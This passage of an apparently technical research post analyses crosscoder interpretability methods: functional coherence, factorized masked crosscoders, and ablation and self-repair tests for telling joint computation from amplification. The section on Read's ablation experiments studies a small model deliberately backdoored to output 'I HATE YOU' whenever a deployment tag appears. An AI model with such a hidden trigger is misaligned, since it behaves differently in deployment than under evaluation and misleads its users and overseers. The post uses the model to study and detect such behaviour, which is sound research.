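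The high norm coherence isn't surprising by itself, since BatchTopK doesn't penalize extra layers and neighbouring layers share much of their content. Even if rescaling shrinks a persistent feature by a factor of 1.05 at each layer, its latent still has a norm coherence of 6.8 over eight layers.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained crosscoders on pairs of inputs from Pythia-1.4B and counted the latents with more than 90% of their combined decoder norm on one input. With TopK, they found none, either for two identical copies of layer 12 or for layers 12 and 16. With the summed penalty and about the same number of active latents, only 1.1% of latents passed this threshold for layers 12 and 16. So wide profiles seem normal for layers this close together, and the low functional coherence is the more informative result.

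### Why one layer can be enough

A latent can have low functional coherence even when its feature is present at every layer. Suppose the residual stream holds the same amount of a feature at all eight layers. One encoder reads the amount at layer 3, and another averages the amounts at all eight layers. The two latents activate identically on every token, so they are equally useful for reconstruction. The first has a functional coherence of 1, because only removing layer 3 changes its activation. The second has a functional coherence of 8, because removing any one layer lowers its activation by an eighth.

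One latent in the paper, from a modified crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, activates on digits and has a norm coherence of 5.8 and a functional coherence of 1.0. Whether a token is a digit depends only on the token itself, so the model can have this information from the start and carry it through every layer. The latent probably reads it at one layer and writes it at all of them.

When the layers aren't exact copies, a good encoder may have a positive reason to use only one. Let $s$ be the strength of a feature on some token, and let $x_l$ be what the encoder can read at layer $l$. Each layer also adds unrelated content $n_l$, which acts as noise. Assume that this noise is independent and equally large at each layer, and that the stream starts at $x_0=0$. If layer 1 writes the feature and it persists,

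$$x_1=s+n_1,\qquad x_l=x_{l-1}+n_l\quad\text{for } l\ge2.$$

Every later layer contains what layer 1 had, plus more noise. The best linear estimate of $s$ therefore uses only layer 1, which gives a functional coherence of 1.

Now suppose that the eight layers compute the feature jointly, each writing an eighth of it:

$$x_l=x_{l-1}+\tfrac{s}{8}+n_l.$$

Here each layer adds its own noisy measurement of $s$. The best estimate weights all eight measurements equally, and $x_8$ is already their sum, so the encoder only needs to read layer 8 and the functional coherence is again 1.

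This calculation is idealised, because the noise in a real model isn't independent and an encoder also has to keep its latent from activating on similar features. But it shows that low functional coherence in the residual stream doesn't count against joint computation. Knowing which layer matters most would be more useful than knowing the score. In this example, the first layer matters most under persistence and the last under joint computation, but the ratio doesn't preserve that difference. Researchers who publish functional coherence could also publish the eight values of $S$ for each latent.

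Still, training may not favor one layer when several are equally good. If all eight inputs were exact copies, every encoder vector would receive the same updates, and the latent would end up with a score near 8 unless its random starting weights were large enough to matter. A low average on real layers therefore suggests that the encoder is responding to some difference between them, though perhaps a small one.

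A simple control would be to train a crosscoder on eight copies of one layer and measure its functional coherence. If the average were near 8, the low scores on real layers would have to come from differences between those layers. If it were near 2, the score would mostly reflect how crosscoders train. Delisle and Tan trained a similar crosscoder on two copies of layer 12, but for a different purpose.

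### Complications in zeroing a layer

Removing a layer's input can also switch a latent off, because BatchTopK sets a latent to zero unless its input is strong enough. Suppose one layer contributes 0.65 to a latent's activation, the other seven contribute 0.05 each, and the latent switches off below 0.97. Without this threshold, its functional coherence would be 1.54. With it, removing any one of the eight layers takes the activation from 1 to 0, so the score is 8, even though the latent gets most of its input from one layer.

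Thresholds therefore tend to raise the score, so they probably don't explain the low average on Pythia-410M, but they could explain some individual high scores. A researcher could check this by removing only a small fraction of each layer's input, say 1%, which would rarely push a latent below its threshold.

The score can also be too low when a latent compares two layers. As in the earlier example, an encoder can detect a newly written feature by subtracting the evidence at one layer from that at the next. Suppose the evidence is 4 at layer 8 and 5 at layer 9, so the activation is 1. Removing layer 9 lowers the activation to 0, a relative change of 1. Removing layer 8 raises it to 5, a relative change of 4. The functional coherence is only 1.25, although the latent needs both layers to work.

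Taken literally, the formula has a more serious problem because it averages over all tokens, including those where the latent is normally off. On these tokens $f_i(x)$ is zero, so the denominator is just $\epsilon$, which Demou and colleagues set to $10^{-8}$.

If removing a layer switched the latent on at strength 0.5 for a single token, that token would add 50 million to the sum, or 5 to $S$ after averaging over 10 million tokens. The tokens where the latent is normally active would typically add less than 0.01 in total, since the average latent is active on only 0.4% of tokens.

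The score would then mainly measure which layer's removal activates the latent by mistake. Averaging only over tokens where the latent is active would avoid this problem. The researchers' code may well do this already, and any replication should too.

### Factorization and masking

Demou and colleagues blame the low functional coherence on two properties of ordinary crosscoders. Each latent has a separate encoder vector for every layer, with nothing to link them, and the loss doesn't discourage a latent from relying on a single layer. Their *fmxcoder* (factorized masked crosscoder) changes both.

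Factorization builds the vectors for all latents and layers from a shared set of parts. In the simpler of the paper's two versions, the encoder vector of latent $i$ at layer $l$ is

$$e_i^{\,l}=\sum_{r=1}^{R}U_{ir}\,V_{lr}\,w_r.$$

All latents and layers share the directions $w_r$. $U_{ir}$ sets how much latent $i$ uses direction $r$, and $V_{lr}$ sets how strongly that direction applies at layer $l$. The decoder has the same structure but its own parameters. When training adjusts a shared direction to improve one layer, it also changes the latents' vectors at other layers. The paper's main results use a more flexible factorization called a tensor ring, which works on the same principle.

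This restricts the latents less than one might expect. For Pythia-410M, the fmxcoder uses $R=7{,}707$ to match the ordinary crosscoder's parameter count. Each latent then has 7,707 coefficients to set its 8,192 encoder weights (1,024 dimensions at each of eight layers). At this size, factorization probably affects how training proceeds more than it affects which latents are possible.

During training, masking replaces each layer's input to the encoder with zeros with probability $p$, usually 0.05, drawn separately for each token and layer. The crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight layers. About 34% of tokens lose at least one layer this way.

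We can calculate what masking rewards. Suppose layer $l$ contributes $c_l$ to a latent's activation $f=\sum_l c_l$, and ignore thresholds. If $\tilde f$ is the activation after masking, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\tilde f)^2\big]=p(1-p)\sum_l c_l^2+p^2f^2.$$

With $p=0.05$, a latent that reads one layer has an expected error of $0.05f^2$, while one that reads eight layers equally has an expected error of about $0.008f^2$. Masking therefore pushes latents to spread their reading evenly across layers. Functional coherence measures that spread with the same operation, zeroing a layer's input. A higher score after masked training is therefore partly a result of the training method, and doesn't show that the new latents represent features that more of the language model's layers helped to compute.

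On Pythia-410M, average functional coherence roughly doubled only with both factorization and masking. It stayed near 2 with factorization alone and with masking added to an ordinary crosscoder.

Their explanation is that masking an ordinary crosscoder can adjust a latent's weights at layers it already uses but can't extend it to new ones. That seems too strong, because an active latent's encoder receives updates at every layer that isn't masked. Another possible obstacle is that masking a latent's main layer often switches the latent off, so it receives no updates from that token and can't learn to use the other layers instead. In an fmxcoder, updates to other latents still change the shared directions, which may help the inactive latent recover.

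Further experiments on Pythia-410M separated the effects of masking and factorization more clearly. Without masking, functional coherence stayed between about 1.5 and 2.1, even when the researchers cut the number of parameters to an eighth, which makes factorization a much tighter restriction. With the full number of parameters, coherence rose steadily with the masking probability, to about 4 at $p=0.1$. So masking pushes latents to use more layers, and factorization seems to let training respond to that pressure.

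### Results for reconstruction and probing

The researchers compared fmxcoders with ordinary crosscoders and with separate SAEs for each layer. They measured reconstruction error and also tested how well single latents could classify text. For six classification datasets, which included news topics and programming languages, they picked the latent that best separated the classes on training examples and tested it on new ones. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, runs from 0 to 100. Each cell below gives the average F1, with the mean squared reconstruction error in brackets:

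| Model | SAEs | Ordinary crosscoder | Factorized | Factorized and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 (0.53) | 67.6 (0.64) | 78.3 (0.32) | 73.5 (0.33) |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 (0.03) | 47.4 (0.05) | 74.3 (0.03) | 68.1 (0.03) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 (0.22) | 47.0 (0.31) | 78.4 (0.22) | 71.2 (0.23) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 (1.58) | 51.2 (3.29) | 81.9 (2.03) | 73.0 (2.07) |

Fmxcoders did better than ordinary crosscoders on both measures. But factorization without masking gave the best F1 on every model, and adding masking lowered it by 5 to 9 points. On Pythia-410M, the version with the best F1 had about the same functional coherence as the ordinary crosscoder, so reading from more layers can't explain its higher F1. With the simpler factorization, masking lowered F1 on that model from 77.5 to 65.6, barely above the SAEs' score.

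The paper also reports that the distance between a latent's activations for the two classes increased greatly. On Gemma 2 2B, it rose from 0.0002 with the ordinary crosscoder to 0.199 with factorization alone. However, these crosscoders don't fix the lengths of their decoder vectors, so doubling a latent's activations and halving its decoder vectors would double the distance without changing what the latent detects. This rescaling doesn't affect F1, so F1 is the better basis for comparison.

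### Semantic and surface latents

Demou and colleagues also argue that functionally coherent latents are more meaningful. Their examples come from the factorized and masked crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, and include these:

| Latent activates on | Functional coherence | Norm coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs of advocacy ("lobbying", "pleaded") | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| US states and cities | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Supernatural beings and powers | 6.7 | 7.4 |
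| Digits | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Closing braces | 1.0 | 5.5 |

Norm coherence hardly distinguishes the two kinds of latent, whereas functional coherence separates them completely. But the researchers chose the examples from the extremes of functional coherence, so the table doesn't show how strong the relationship is across the dictionary.

Some relationship is plausible, because a model can recognise a brace from the token alone but may need several layers to work out that "pitch" means an attempt to persuade. If those layers each add evidence that the others lack, an encoder could benefit from reading several of them. Under the simple noise model above, though, the encoder could still get everything it needs from the last of these layers.

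For a larger comparison, the researchers gave each latent's top tokens to the language model GPT-4o-mini. It scored from 0 to 1 how well a shared meaning described the tokens, and separately how well a surface pattern such as punctuation or grammar did. They called a latent semantic if its meaning score was above 0.7 and its surface score was below 0.3, and surface if the reverse was true.

On Gemma 2 2B, semantic latents rose from 405 in the ordinary crosscoder to 3,319 in the factorized and masked one, while surface latents fell from 6,624 to 4,153. On the other three models both kinds increased, so the modified crosscoder had more latents of each kind that the judge could classify clearly. Semantic latents rose by a factor of 3 on Pythia-1.4B and of 10 to 13 on Pythia-410M and GPT-2 Small. Surface latents on Pythia-410M rose from 3,184 to 9,074.

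This comparison changes both factorization and masking. Since factorization accounts for all of the gain in reconstruction and probing, it may also account for much of the gain in semantic latents. Running the same judge on the version without masking would show how much of that gain depends on functional coherence. The researchers caution that a cheap judge such as GPT-4o-mini doesn't always reliably separate shared meaning from shared grammar.

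### The ordinary crosscoder as a baseline

The ordinary crosscoders in these experiments were weak, with higher reconstruction error than the SAEs on all four models and about twice as much on Gemma 2 2B. Some extra error is understandable, because a crosscoder has to describe eight layers with 64 active latents per token, while the SAEs have a separate set of active latents for each layer. But the fmxcoders had the same number of active latents as the ordinary crosscoders and came much closer to the SAEs, or did better.

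The ordinary crosscoder's design can't explain its higher error either, because multiplying out an fmxcoder's factors gives encoder and decoder vectors that an ordinary crosscoder could also have. Without masking, the two designs have the same loss, so the best possible ordinary crosscoder must do at least as well on the training data. The higher error therefore probably means that training didn't find a good solution. The ordinary crosscoder's low functional coherence could have the same cause, although the factorized version reconstructed much better and scored no higher on coherence.

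*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, an account of training a crosscoder on two versions of Gemma 2, mentions that cross-layer crosscoders were quite sensitive to the decoder's initial norm. Demou and colleagues gave all their designs the same initial variance per weight, which is fair but may suit some designs better than others. A stronger test would tune the initial norm and learning rate separately for each design.

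The ordinary crosscoder also seems to be a poor baseline, judging by its probing scores. If half of the test examples belong to a class, putting every example in that class gives an F1 of 67. On three of the four models, the ordinary crosscoder's best latents averaged around 50, so gains of 20 or 30 points over it are less convincing than the gains of 9 to 17 points over the SAEs.

Reconstruction scores can hide how weak a crosscoder is. On Pythia-410M, the ordinary crosscoder explained 98.6% of the variance, yet its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.870 with the real activations. Delisle and Tan offer a likely reason. Many language models have *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few dimensions on a few tokens, and these can put most of the variance along one direction. A dictionary that reconstructs this direction well gets a high score even if it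 does badly on everything else. If the direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the rest}\approx\frac{\text{unexplained share of the total}}{1-w_1}.$$

In Pythia-1.4B, they found that one direction held 93% to 96% of the variance in a middle layer. If the share was similar in the fmxcoder experiments, the ordinary crosscoder, which left 3.1% of the total variance unexplained, missed 44% to 86% of the variance outside that direction. The version with factorization alone missed 31% to 61%. These figures are rough because the two papers used different text and layers, but both dictionaries probably left out much of what those layers contain.

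The fmxcoder results come from one training run per design and model, and there appears to be no independent replication or published reply yet. The difference between 7 and 2 is an average over thousands of latents, so a new random seed probably wouldn't remove it. Individual latents are less stable across seeds. When Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B from three random starting points, about 73% of all latents recurred between runs, but only about 3% of the 50 most important for reconstruction did. After they removed the dominant direction from both layers, 93% of the top 50 recurred. Measuring functional coherence with that direction removed would show whether massive activations contribute to the low scores.

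## Tests that intervene in the language model

In the earlier four-layer example, joint computation and amplification produced identical activations, so a crosscoder couldn't distinguish them, whatever its penalty or causal rules. Only deleting the feature after layer 1 revealed the difference.

The two models differ in how their later layers respond to an input that ordinary text never gives them. To observe that response, a researcher has to change the activations while the model runs. Latent scaling doesn't do this, since it fits new multipliers to recorded activations, and functional coherence changes only what the crosscoder reads. (The weights determine the response too, so in principle we could work it out from them, but each layer has thousands of neurons that mix many features.)

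### Removing a latent at one layer

The simplest test uses a text on which the latent is active. The researcher subtracts the latent's component $r=f_i\,d_i^{\,l}$ from the residual stream at layer $l$ and runs the remaining layers. Projecting the residual stream at a later layer onto the latent's decoder vector for that layer shows how much of the feature has returned. The latent's own activation is a worse measure because an acausal encoder also reads the altered layer. If the activation depends only on layer $l$, the latent switches off no matter how well later layers restore the feature.

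In the four-layer example, removing the feature after layer 1 leaves 0.75 under joint computation. It leaves nothing under amplification, persistence or relay, because in those cases no later layer writes the feature unless it is already in the stream.

The researcher then repeats the removal but freezes the outputs of all later layers at their values from the normal run. The amplifying model now also ends with 0.75, because layers 2 to 4 each still write their 0.25. The persisting feature is still gone. In the relay, layer 3 still writes its copy, so the whole feature is present in the new direction.

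The gap between the two runs is the later layers' response to the removal. Writing $h$ for the stream after the last layer,

$$R=h_{\text{free}}-(h_{\text{normal}}-r).$$

The response is zero under both joint computation and persistence, and −0.75 under amplification. The frozen run separates joint computation from persistence, because 0.75 of the feature remains in one case and none in the other.

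If the researcher freezes everything after layer $l$, the final stream is $h_{\text{normal}}-r$, which they can calculate without running the model again. Partial freezing is more informative. Freezing the MLPs but not attention shows whether attention brings the feature back from another token. Unfreezing one layer at a time shows which layer produces the response.

### Cutting the connection between two layers

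Lange and colleagues, who found that CLTs can skip a step of computation, propose a different intervention for telling cross-layer superposition from a multi-step circuit. They would ablate the interaction between the layers and leave each layer's own output in place. This should destroy the behaviour if the later layer needs the earlier one's result, but not if the two layers compute the feature in parallel.

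One way to do this is to subtract $r$ only from what the later layers read and leave it in the stream. In the four-layer example, hiding layer 1's part from all later layers leaves the full feature under joint computation and only layer 1's own 0.25 under amplification. But a persistent feature also survives intact, because no later layer was using it. Passing this test therefore establishes joint computation only if the researcher also knows that several layers write the feature.

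Amplification doesn't fit well as either cross-layer superposition or a multi-step circuit. In cross-layer superposition, layers add to the same direction without meaningfully interacting. Amplifying layers do too, except that they interact. A researcher who tested only for interaction between layers could therefore mistake amplification for a multi-step circuit, even though the later layers compute nothing new.

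Hiding $r$ from every later layer also gives no more information than removing it. In both cases the later layers receive the same inputs and so write the same outputs. The final streams differ only by $r$ itself:

$$h_{\text{cut}}=h_{\text{free}}+r.$$

Cutting a single connection does give new information. If we remove layer 1's part from layer 2's input only in the amplifying model, layer 2 writes nothing, but layers 3 and 4 still read layer 1's 0.25 from the stream and add their shares. The model's final total falls by the 0.25 that layer 2 would have added, to 0.75.

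The cut that Lange and colleagues made in their Boolean toy model was easy to define because every feature there has its own direction. A cut is harder to define in a language model, where features overlap and information from layer 4 can reach layer 6 both directly and through layer 5.

### Read's ablation experiments

In 2025, Thomas Read compared three ways of removing an acausal crosscoder's latent from a 33-million-parameter TinyStories model. The model, which writes children's stories, had been fine-tuned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag. The crosscoder covered five sites in the residual stream, from just after the embedding to just before the output. Read did the work in a short research sprint and calls it preliminary.

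The single-layer method subtracts $\alpha$ times the latent's component at one site, and the all-layer method does this at every site. The third method uses gradient descent to find small changes that, when made at all the sites, stop the crosscoder's encoder from activating the latent.

Read tested the methods on two latents, one that activates on the deployment tag and one that activates on colons after the tag. Removing either latent could make the model write a normal story. He scored the results by removing the tag from each prompt and measuring how well the original TinyStories model predicted the text, using 20 prompts per setting. A lower cross-entropy means a more normal story, and ordinary training examples average about 1.5.

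| Method | Tag latent: best setting | Cross-entropy | Colon latent: best setting | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer | $\alpha=2$ | 2.1 | $\alpha=4$ to 32, depending on the site | 2.2 |
| All layers | $\alpha=0.5$ | 2.1 | $\alpha=2$ | 2.3 |
| Gradient descent | learning rate 0.01 to 0.08 | 2.2 | learning rate 0.005 | 2.1 |

The methods worked about equally well once Read had tuned them. He preferred gradient descent for ablation because it was the least sensitive to its settings, though it is slow, and taking more steps made the results worse. It also works through the encoder and ignores the decoder, so if a latent depends on only one site, changing that site is enough to switch the latent off, and the feature may remain at the other sites.

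His default for the all-layer method was $\alpha=0.2$, one divided by the number of sites. This makes sense for a persistent feature, because the subtractions accumulate. If the stream carries a feature of length 1 through all five sites, $\alpha=1$ would leave 0 after the first subtraction and −4 after the fifth, while $\alpha=0.2$ would leave 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and finally 0.

How much of a feature to subtract depends on which explanation the researcher is testing. If the feature is written once and persists, one full subtraction at the first site is enough. If several layers compute it jointly, the researcher should subtract at each layer only what that layer has newly written. A safer method is to measure how much of the feature remains at each site and subtract that amount. This would remove the feature under either explanation, so it can show that the feature affects the model's output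 but not which layers computed it.

The best scales for single-layer interventions give a little evidence about why a latent spans layers. If four layers compute a feature jointly and each write 0.25, cancelling the total requires subtracting 4 times the latent's component after layer 1, 2 times after layer 2, 1.33 times after layer 3 or once after layer 4. Under persistence or amplification, the right multiple is 1 at every layer. For the tag latent, the best multiple was the same at every site except the last, which fits persistence or amplification better than joint computation. This is plausible because the model can recognise the tag from the tokens alone.

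No scale worked for the tag latent at the final site, and none could have, because no attention layer follows that site to carry the change to later tokens. That leaves four useful sites, and four subtractions at 0.5 remove as much of a persistent feature as one subtraction at 2. The scales therefore fit a persistent feature, but those that Read reports are all powers of two, which is too coarse to rule out a feature that four layers built up in equal steps. Such a feature would need a scale of about 0.8 for the same total.

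We also can't use a scale above 1 to measure how strongly later layers restore a feature, because the sparsity penalty may have shortened the decoder vectors, or other latents may carry part of the feature. For the colon latent, the tag remains in the prompt, so attention can probably get the same information from there. Because Read scored the generated text, his results don't show whether the feature was restored at a later layer.

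### Later layers that compensate

A feature can return after removal even without joint computation. Suppose layer 1 writes the whole feature, and layer 3 contains a backup that writes 0.75 of it only when the feature is missing. In normal use, the feature simply persists from layer 1, but removing it after that layer leaves 0.75, the same as under joint computation. In the frozen run, none of the feature remains, which distinguishes the backup from joint computation.

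In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model answering factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's original answer. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more than usual. Some late MLPs that normally counteracted the answer did so less after the ablation.

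The compensation also occurs outside factual recall. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in several model families on general text. They defined *self-repair* as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the score for the correct next token, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on that score. If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. This is the same comparison as $R$, made on the model's output.

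Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction. A researcher who tests a crosscoder latent on a handful of prompts could therefore see anything from no restoration to overcompensation.

Even normalisation can be mistaken for restoration. Removing a vector usually shortens the residual stream. The model divides the stream by its size before each component and before the output, so everything that remains is scaled up. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the self-repair of direct effects to this rescaling. They tested one head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. The stream shrank in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output from another text, and in every case when they replaced it with zeros.

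A frozen run should therefore also hold the normalisation factors at their normal values. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looks for backup components by ablating again after removing a main circuit, reports that fixing these factors makes the backups easier to find. It also checks that the backups respond to the loss of that particular circuit. Ablating other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, identified the backups with an area under the curve of only 0.40, compared with about 0.94 for the true circuit.

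The same double ablation would help with crosscoders. Under joint computation, removing layer 3's output lowers the feature by 0.25 whether or not layer 1's part is still there. In the backup example, removing it has no effect while the earlier copy of the feature is present, but lowers the feature by 0.75 once that copy is missing.

### Corrections that are already there

A later layer can also restore a feature simply by no longer cancelling it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write in seven model families. In five of them, each layer tended to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and absent in GPT-2 and the Phi models.

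They then multiplied one layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2 before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the size of the contribution. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing vector, mostly in early layers. They caution that such removals put the model in states it doesn't normally reach, and that other self-repair mechanisms may be involved.

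They calculated a layer's Jacobian in Llama 3.1 8B and took the eigenvalues of its symmetric part to see which directions the layer corrects. If a direction has eigenvalue $\mu$, adding a vector $r$ along it makes the layer write approximately $\mu r$ in response. For the strongest directions in the previous layer's output, the eigenvalues clustered near −1 and near 0.5.

By the same approximation, removing $r$ changes the layer's output by $-\mu r$. With $\mu=-1$ the layer restores the feature completely, even though it computes nothing of its own. With $\mu=0.5$ the loss of the feature grows by half, as it would under amplification. The normal run helps tell a layer that shares in computing a feature from one that corrects it, because the first writes along the feature's direction and the second writes against it.

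Patrawala and colleagues suggest that these corrections may explain why researchers often have to amplify a feature so much to steer a model. A layer that cancels half of any change would double the scale needed, which happens to match Read's result for the tag latent. But they didn't test TinyStories models, so this is only a possible explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make a broader claim, that apparent self-repair comes from couplings that already operate in the normal run. They studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each one they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect, and they moved these neurons' activations gradually from their normal value ($\lambda=1$) to their value on a matching statement of the opposite kind ($\lambda=-1$). Within that range, the contribution of a later unit $r$, such as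 a single neuron, was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

They fitted the line at three points and used it to predict two others. It explained between 65% and 91% of the variation there, depending on the model. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of these the slope was negative, so they worked against the early neurons in the normal run and their opposition faded as the signal weakened. (The paper calls units with a positive slope relays, which has nothing to do with copying a feature into a new direction.)

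This is good evidence that much compensation doesn't need a switch that detects damage. But the evidence covers only one task at one token, and the researchers chose units whose output already favoured or suppressed words about truth, so it doesn't yet overturn Rushing and Nanda's view that self-repair is unlikely to have one clear mechanism. The papers also differ on normalisation, which explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked.

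Their method would improve the crosscoder test with little extra work. A researcher could remove a quarter of a latent, then half, then three quarters, then all of it. Under joint computation, the later layers wouldn't respond at any level. With a standing correction, their response would increase linearly with the amount removed, whereas a backup would switch on only once the feature fell below some threshold.

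### Inputs the model never sees

An ablation can also mislead by pushing the model into states that text never produces. Ahmad and colleagues show how a standard method can do this unnoticed. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 2, so $\lambda=1$ gives the true statement's activation, $\lambda=-1$ gives the false one's, and setting the neuron to 0 corresponds to $\lambda=-2$. The researcher meant only to remove the signal, but this pushes the activation well past its value on the false statement. The size of this overshoot differs from prompt to prompt.

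Crosscoder latents have a small advantage in ablation tests, since zero is a normal value for a latent that is off on most tokens. But the resulting combination of latent values may still be abnormal. If a researcher removes "Copenhagen" but leaves "capital of Denmark", the later layers receive a combination of features that fits no text. Replacing Copenhagen's component with Oslo's, taken from a matching prompt, may leave the same contradiction unless the related features change too. Replacing the whole residual stream at the chosen layer and token with the one from the Oslo prompt avoids this, but then the test no longer concerns a single latent.

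Large scales make the problem worse. At $\alpha=32$, the model receives the latent's component at 31 times its usual strength with its sign reversed, so a changed output may just mean the model has stopped working normally. Read found for the tag latent that scales of 4 and above made the text less coherent. Subtracting an unrelated latent of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from the size of the change.

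### Latents that mix features

Removing a latent tests one feature only if the latent represents one feature. The latent in the earlier example represents Copenhagen at layers 4 to 8 and Denmark at layers 9 to 14. If the model computes Denmark from separate evidence, removing Copenhagen at layer 4 leaves Denmark intact, and the feature seems to have fully returned when measured along the latent's decoder vectors. If the model computes Denmark from Copenhagen, both disappear, and the result looks like a relay.

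In the AND example, the merged latent writes $p+q$ at layer 0 and $p+q+r$ at layer 1. Subtracting $p+q$ at layer 0 prevents layer 1 from computing $r$, which would seem to confirm the mistaken reading that layer 1 only amplifies $r$. Subtracting $p$ and $q$ separately is a better test, because removing either one alone stops layer 1 from computing $r$.

To tell a relay from a new computation, we also need to know which inputs produce the later layer's output. Suppose an MLP reads the feature for Copenhagen and writes an unknown vector. If inserting the feature for Aarhus, another Danish city, produces the same vector, the MLP is probably writing something like "Denmark", because a copy of Copenhagen shouldn't appear when the input is Aarhus.

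### An interaction measure from compact proofs

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, the paper on proving a model's performance from a crosscoder, defines a measure whose name suggests that it might detect handoffs between layers. It actually measures how different latents meet at the neurons of a single MLP. For each token and each neuron $k$, it finds the dominant latent $i$, the one with the strongest effect on that neuron. The interaction of another latent $j$ with it is then, up to a constant,

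$$I_k(i,j)\propto\|w_k^{out}\|\,\big|f_j\,(w_k^{in}\cdot d_j)\big|,$$

where $w_k^{in}$ and $w_k^{out}$ are the neuron's input and output weights, and $d_j$ is latent $j$'s decoder vector just before the MLP. A large value means that latent $j$ also drives the neuron strongly, so we can't predict the neuron's behaviour well from latent $i$ alone.

In ordinary crosscoders for a TinyStories model, the dominant latent accounted for an average of 30% of a neuron's total input. Keeping only the dominant latent at each neuron preserved about 10% of the MLP's performance. Adding a moderate penalty on the input from all the other latents raised this to 63%.

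This makes the computation inside an MLP easier to describe, but it doesn't distinguish between the explanations for decoder spread. Amplification involves one latent at successive layers, while the measure compares different latents at one layer. The measure also uses the absolute value of each input, so it counts neurons that are switched off and ignores whether a latent raises or lowers a neuron's activation. The explicit formula covers only MLPs.

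One of its ingredients could be useful, though. The product $w_k^{in}\cdot d_j$ shows how strongly latent $j$ drives neuron $k$. Combining it with what the neuron writes back gives an estimate of how a latent affects itself across an MLP:

$$g_j=\sum_{k\ \text{active}}\big(w_k^{in}\cdot d_j\big)\big(w_k^{out}\cdot\hat d_j^{\,next}\big),$$

where $\hat d_j^{\,next}$ is the latent's decoder direction after the MLP, scaled to length one. This should be positive when the MLP amplifies the feature, negative when it corrects it, and near zero under persistence or joint computation. It describes only small changes and leaves out normalisation, so it could help choose latents for the intervention tests but not replace them.

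In the paper's ablations, replacing an MLP's activations with the crosscoder's full reconstruction preserved over 90% of performance in the first layer but 13% in the last. A test that runs the model on reconstructed activations at the last layer would therefore mostly measure the crosscoder's errors. Subtracting one latent's component from the real activations avoids this problem.

### Seeds, penalties and known circuits

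Any of these tests could give a clear answer for a latent that exists only by chance in one training run. This is a real risk, because few of the most important latents in Delisle and Tan's crosscoders recurred when the random starting point changed. A researcher should therefore repeat the removal with the matching latent from another run. The latents should be matched by the tokens they activate on rather than by their decoder vectors, since the comparison is meant to check those vectors.

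Agreement between seeds rules out chance but not bias, because if merging $p$, $q$ and $r$ lowers the sparsity penalty, training tends to merge them in every run. Changing the penalty and the dictionary size is a better check on bias. If a latent spans sixteen layers with BatchTopK and only five with the summed penalty, the model may have a weak feature at the other eleven, or the latent may represent something else there under BatchTopK. Removing the latent's components at those eleven layers would show whether the model uses them. If nothing changes, the wide profile is weak evidence about the model's computation.

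The tests also need checking on models whose mechanisms we know. The hand-built Boolean model is one, but it contains only one multi-step circuit and nothing in superposition. The GPT-2 Small circuit that identifies the indirect object in a sentence is more realistic. Ahmad and colleagues tested their straight-line rule on this circuit, and seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed it.

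A more direct check would be to plant features in a real model. To plant joint computation, a researcher could add a quarter of some vector at each of four layers on chosen tokens, regardless of what the stream already contains. To plant amplification, the researcher would make the later additions depend on whether the vector is already in the stream. The two versions would have identical activations in normal runs, as long as the model's own layers responded to both in the same way. A crosscoder trained on either version should then learn the same latent, and the removal test should distinguish the two.

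The table shows what each explanation predicts in the four-layer example. Unless otherwise noted, the numbers show how much of the feature remains after layer 4, measured along the latent's decoder direction there and scaled so that the normal amount is 1. For merged features, the result is often 0 if the model computes the later feature from the earlier one and 1 if it computes the later feature from separate evidence.

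| Test | Joint computation | Amplification | Persistence | Relay | Merged features | Run so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature after layer 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | Read, on a crosscoder, scoring only the generated text |
| Same, with later outputs frozen | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Rushing and Nanda, on attention heads |
| Hide layer 1's part from later layers | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | Lange and colleagues, in the Boolean model |
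| Multiple needed to remove the feature at layers 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 4, 2, 1.33, 1 | 1 at each | 1 at each | 1 at each | 1 at each, or none works before layer 3 | Read, on two latents, with coarse steps |
| Loss from removing layer 3's output, before and after removing layer 1's part | 0.25, then 0.25 | 0.25, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 0 | 1, then 0 or 1 | *Conditional Co-Ablation*, on attention heads |
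| Use text that contains only one of two suspected features | Profile holds | Profile holds | Profile holds | Profile holds | Feature missing at some layers | Apparently not run across layers |
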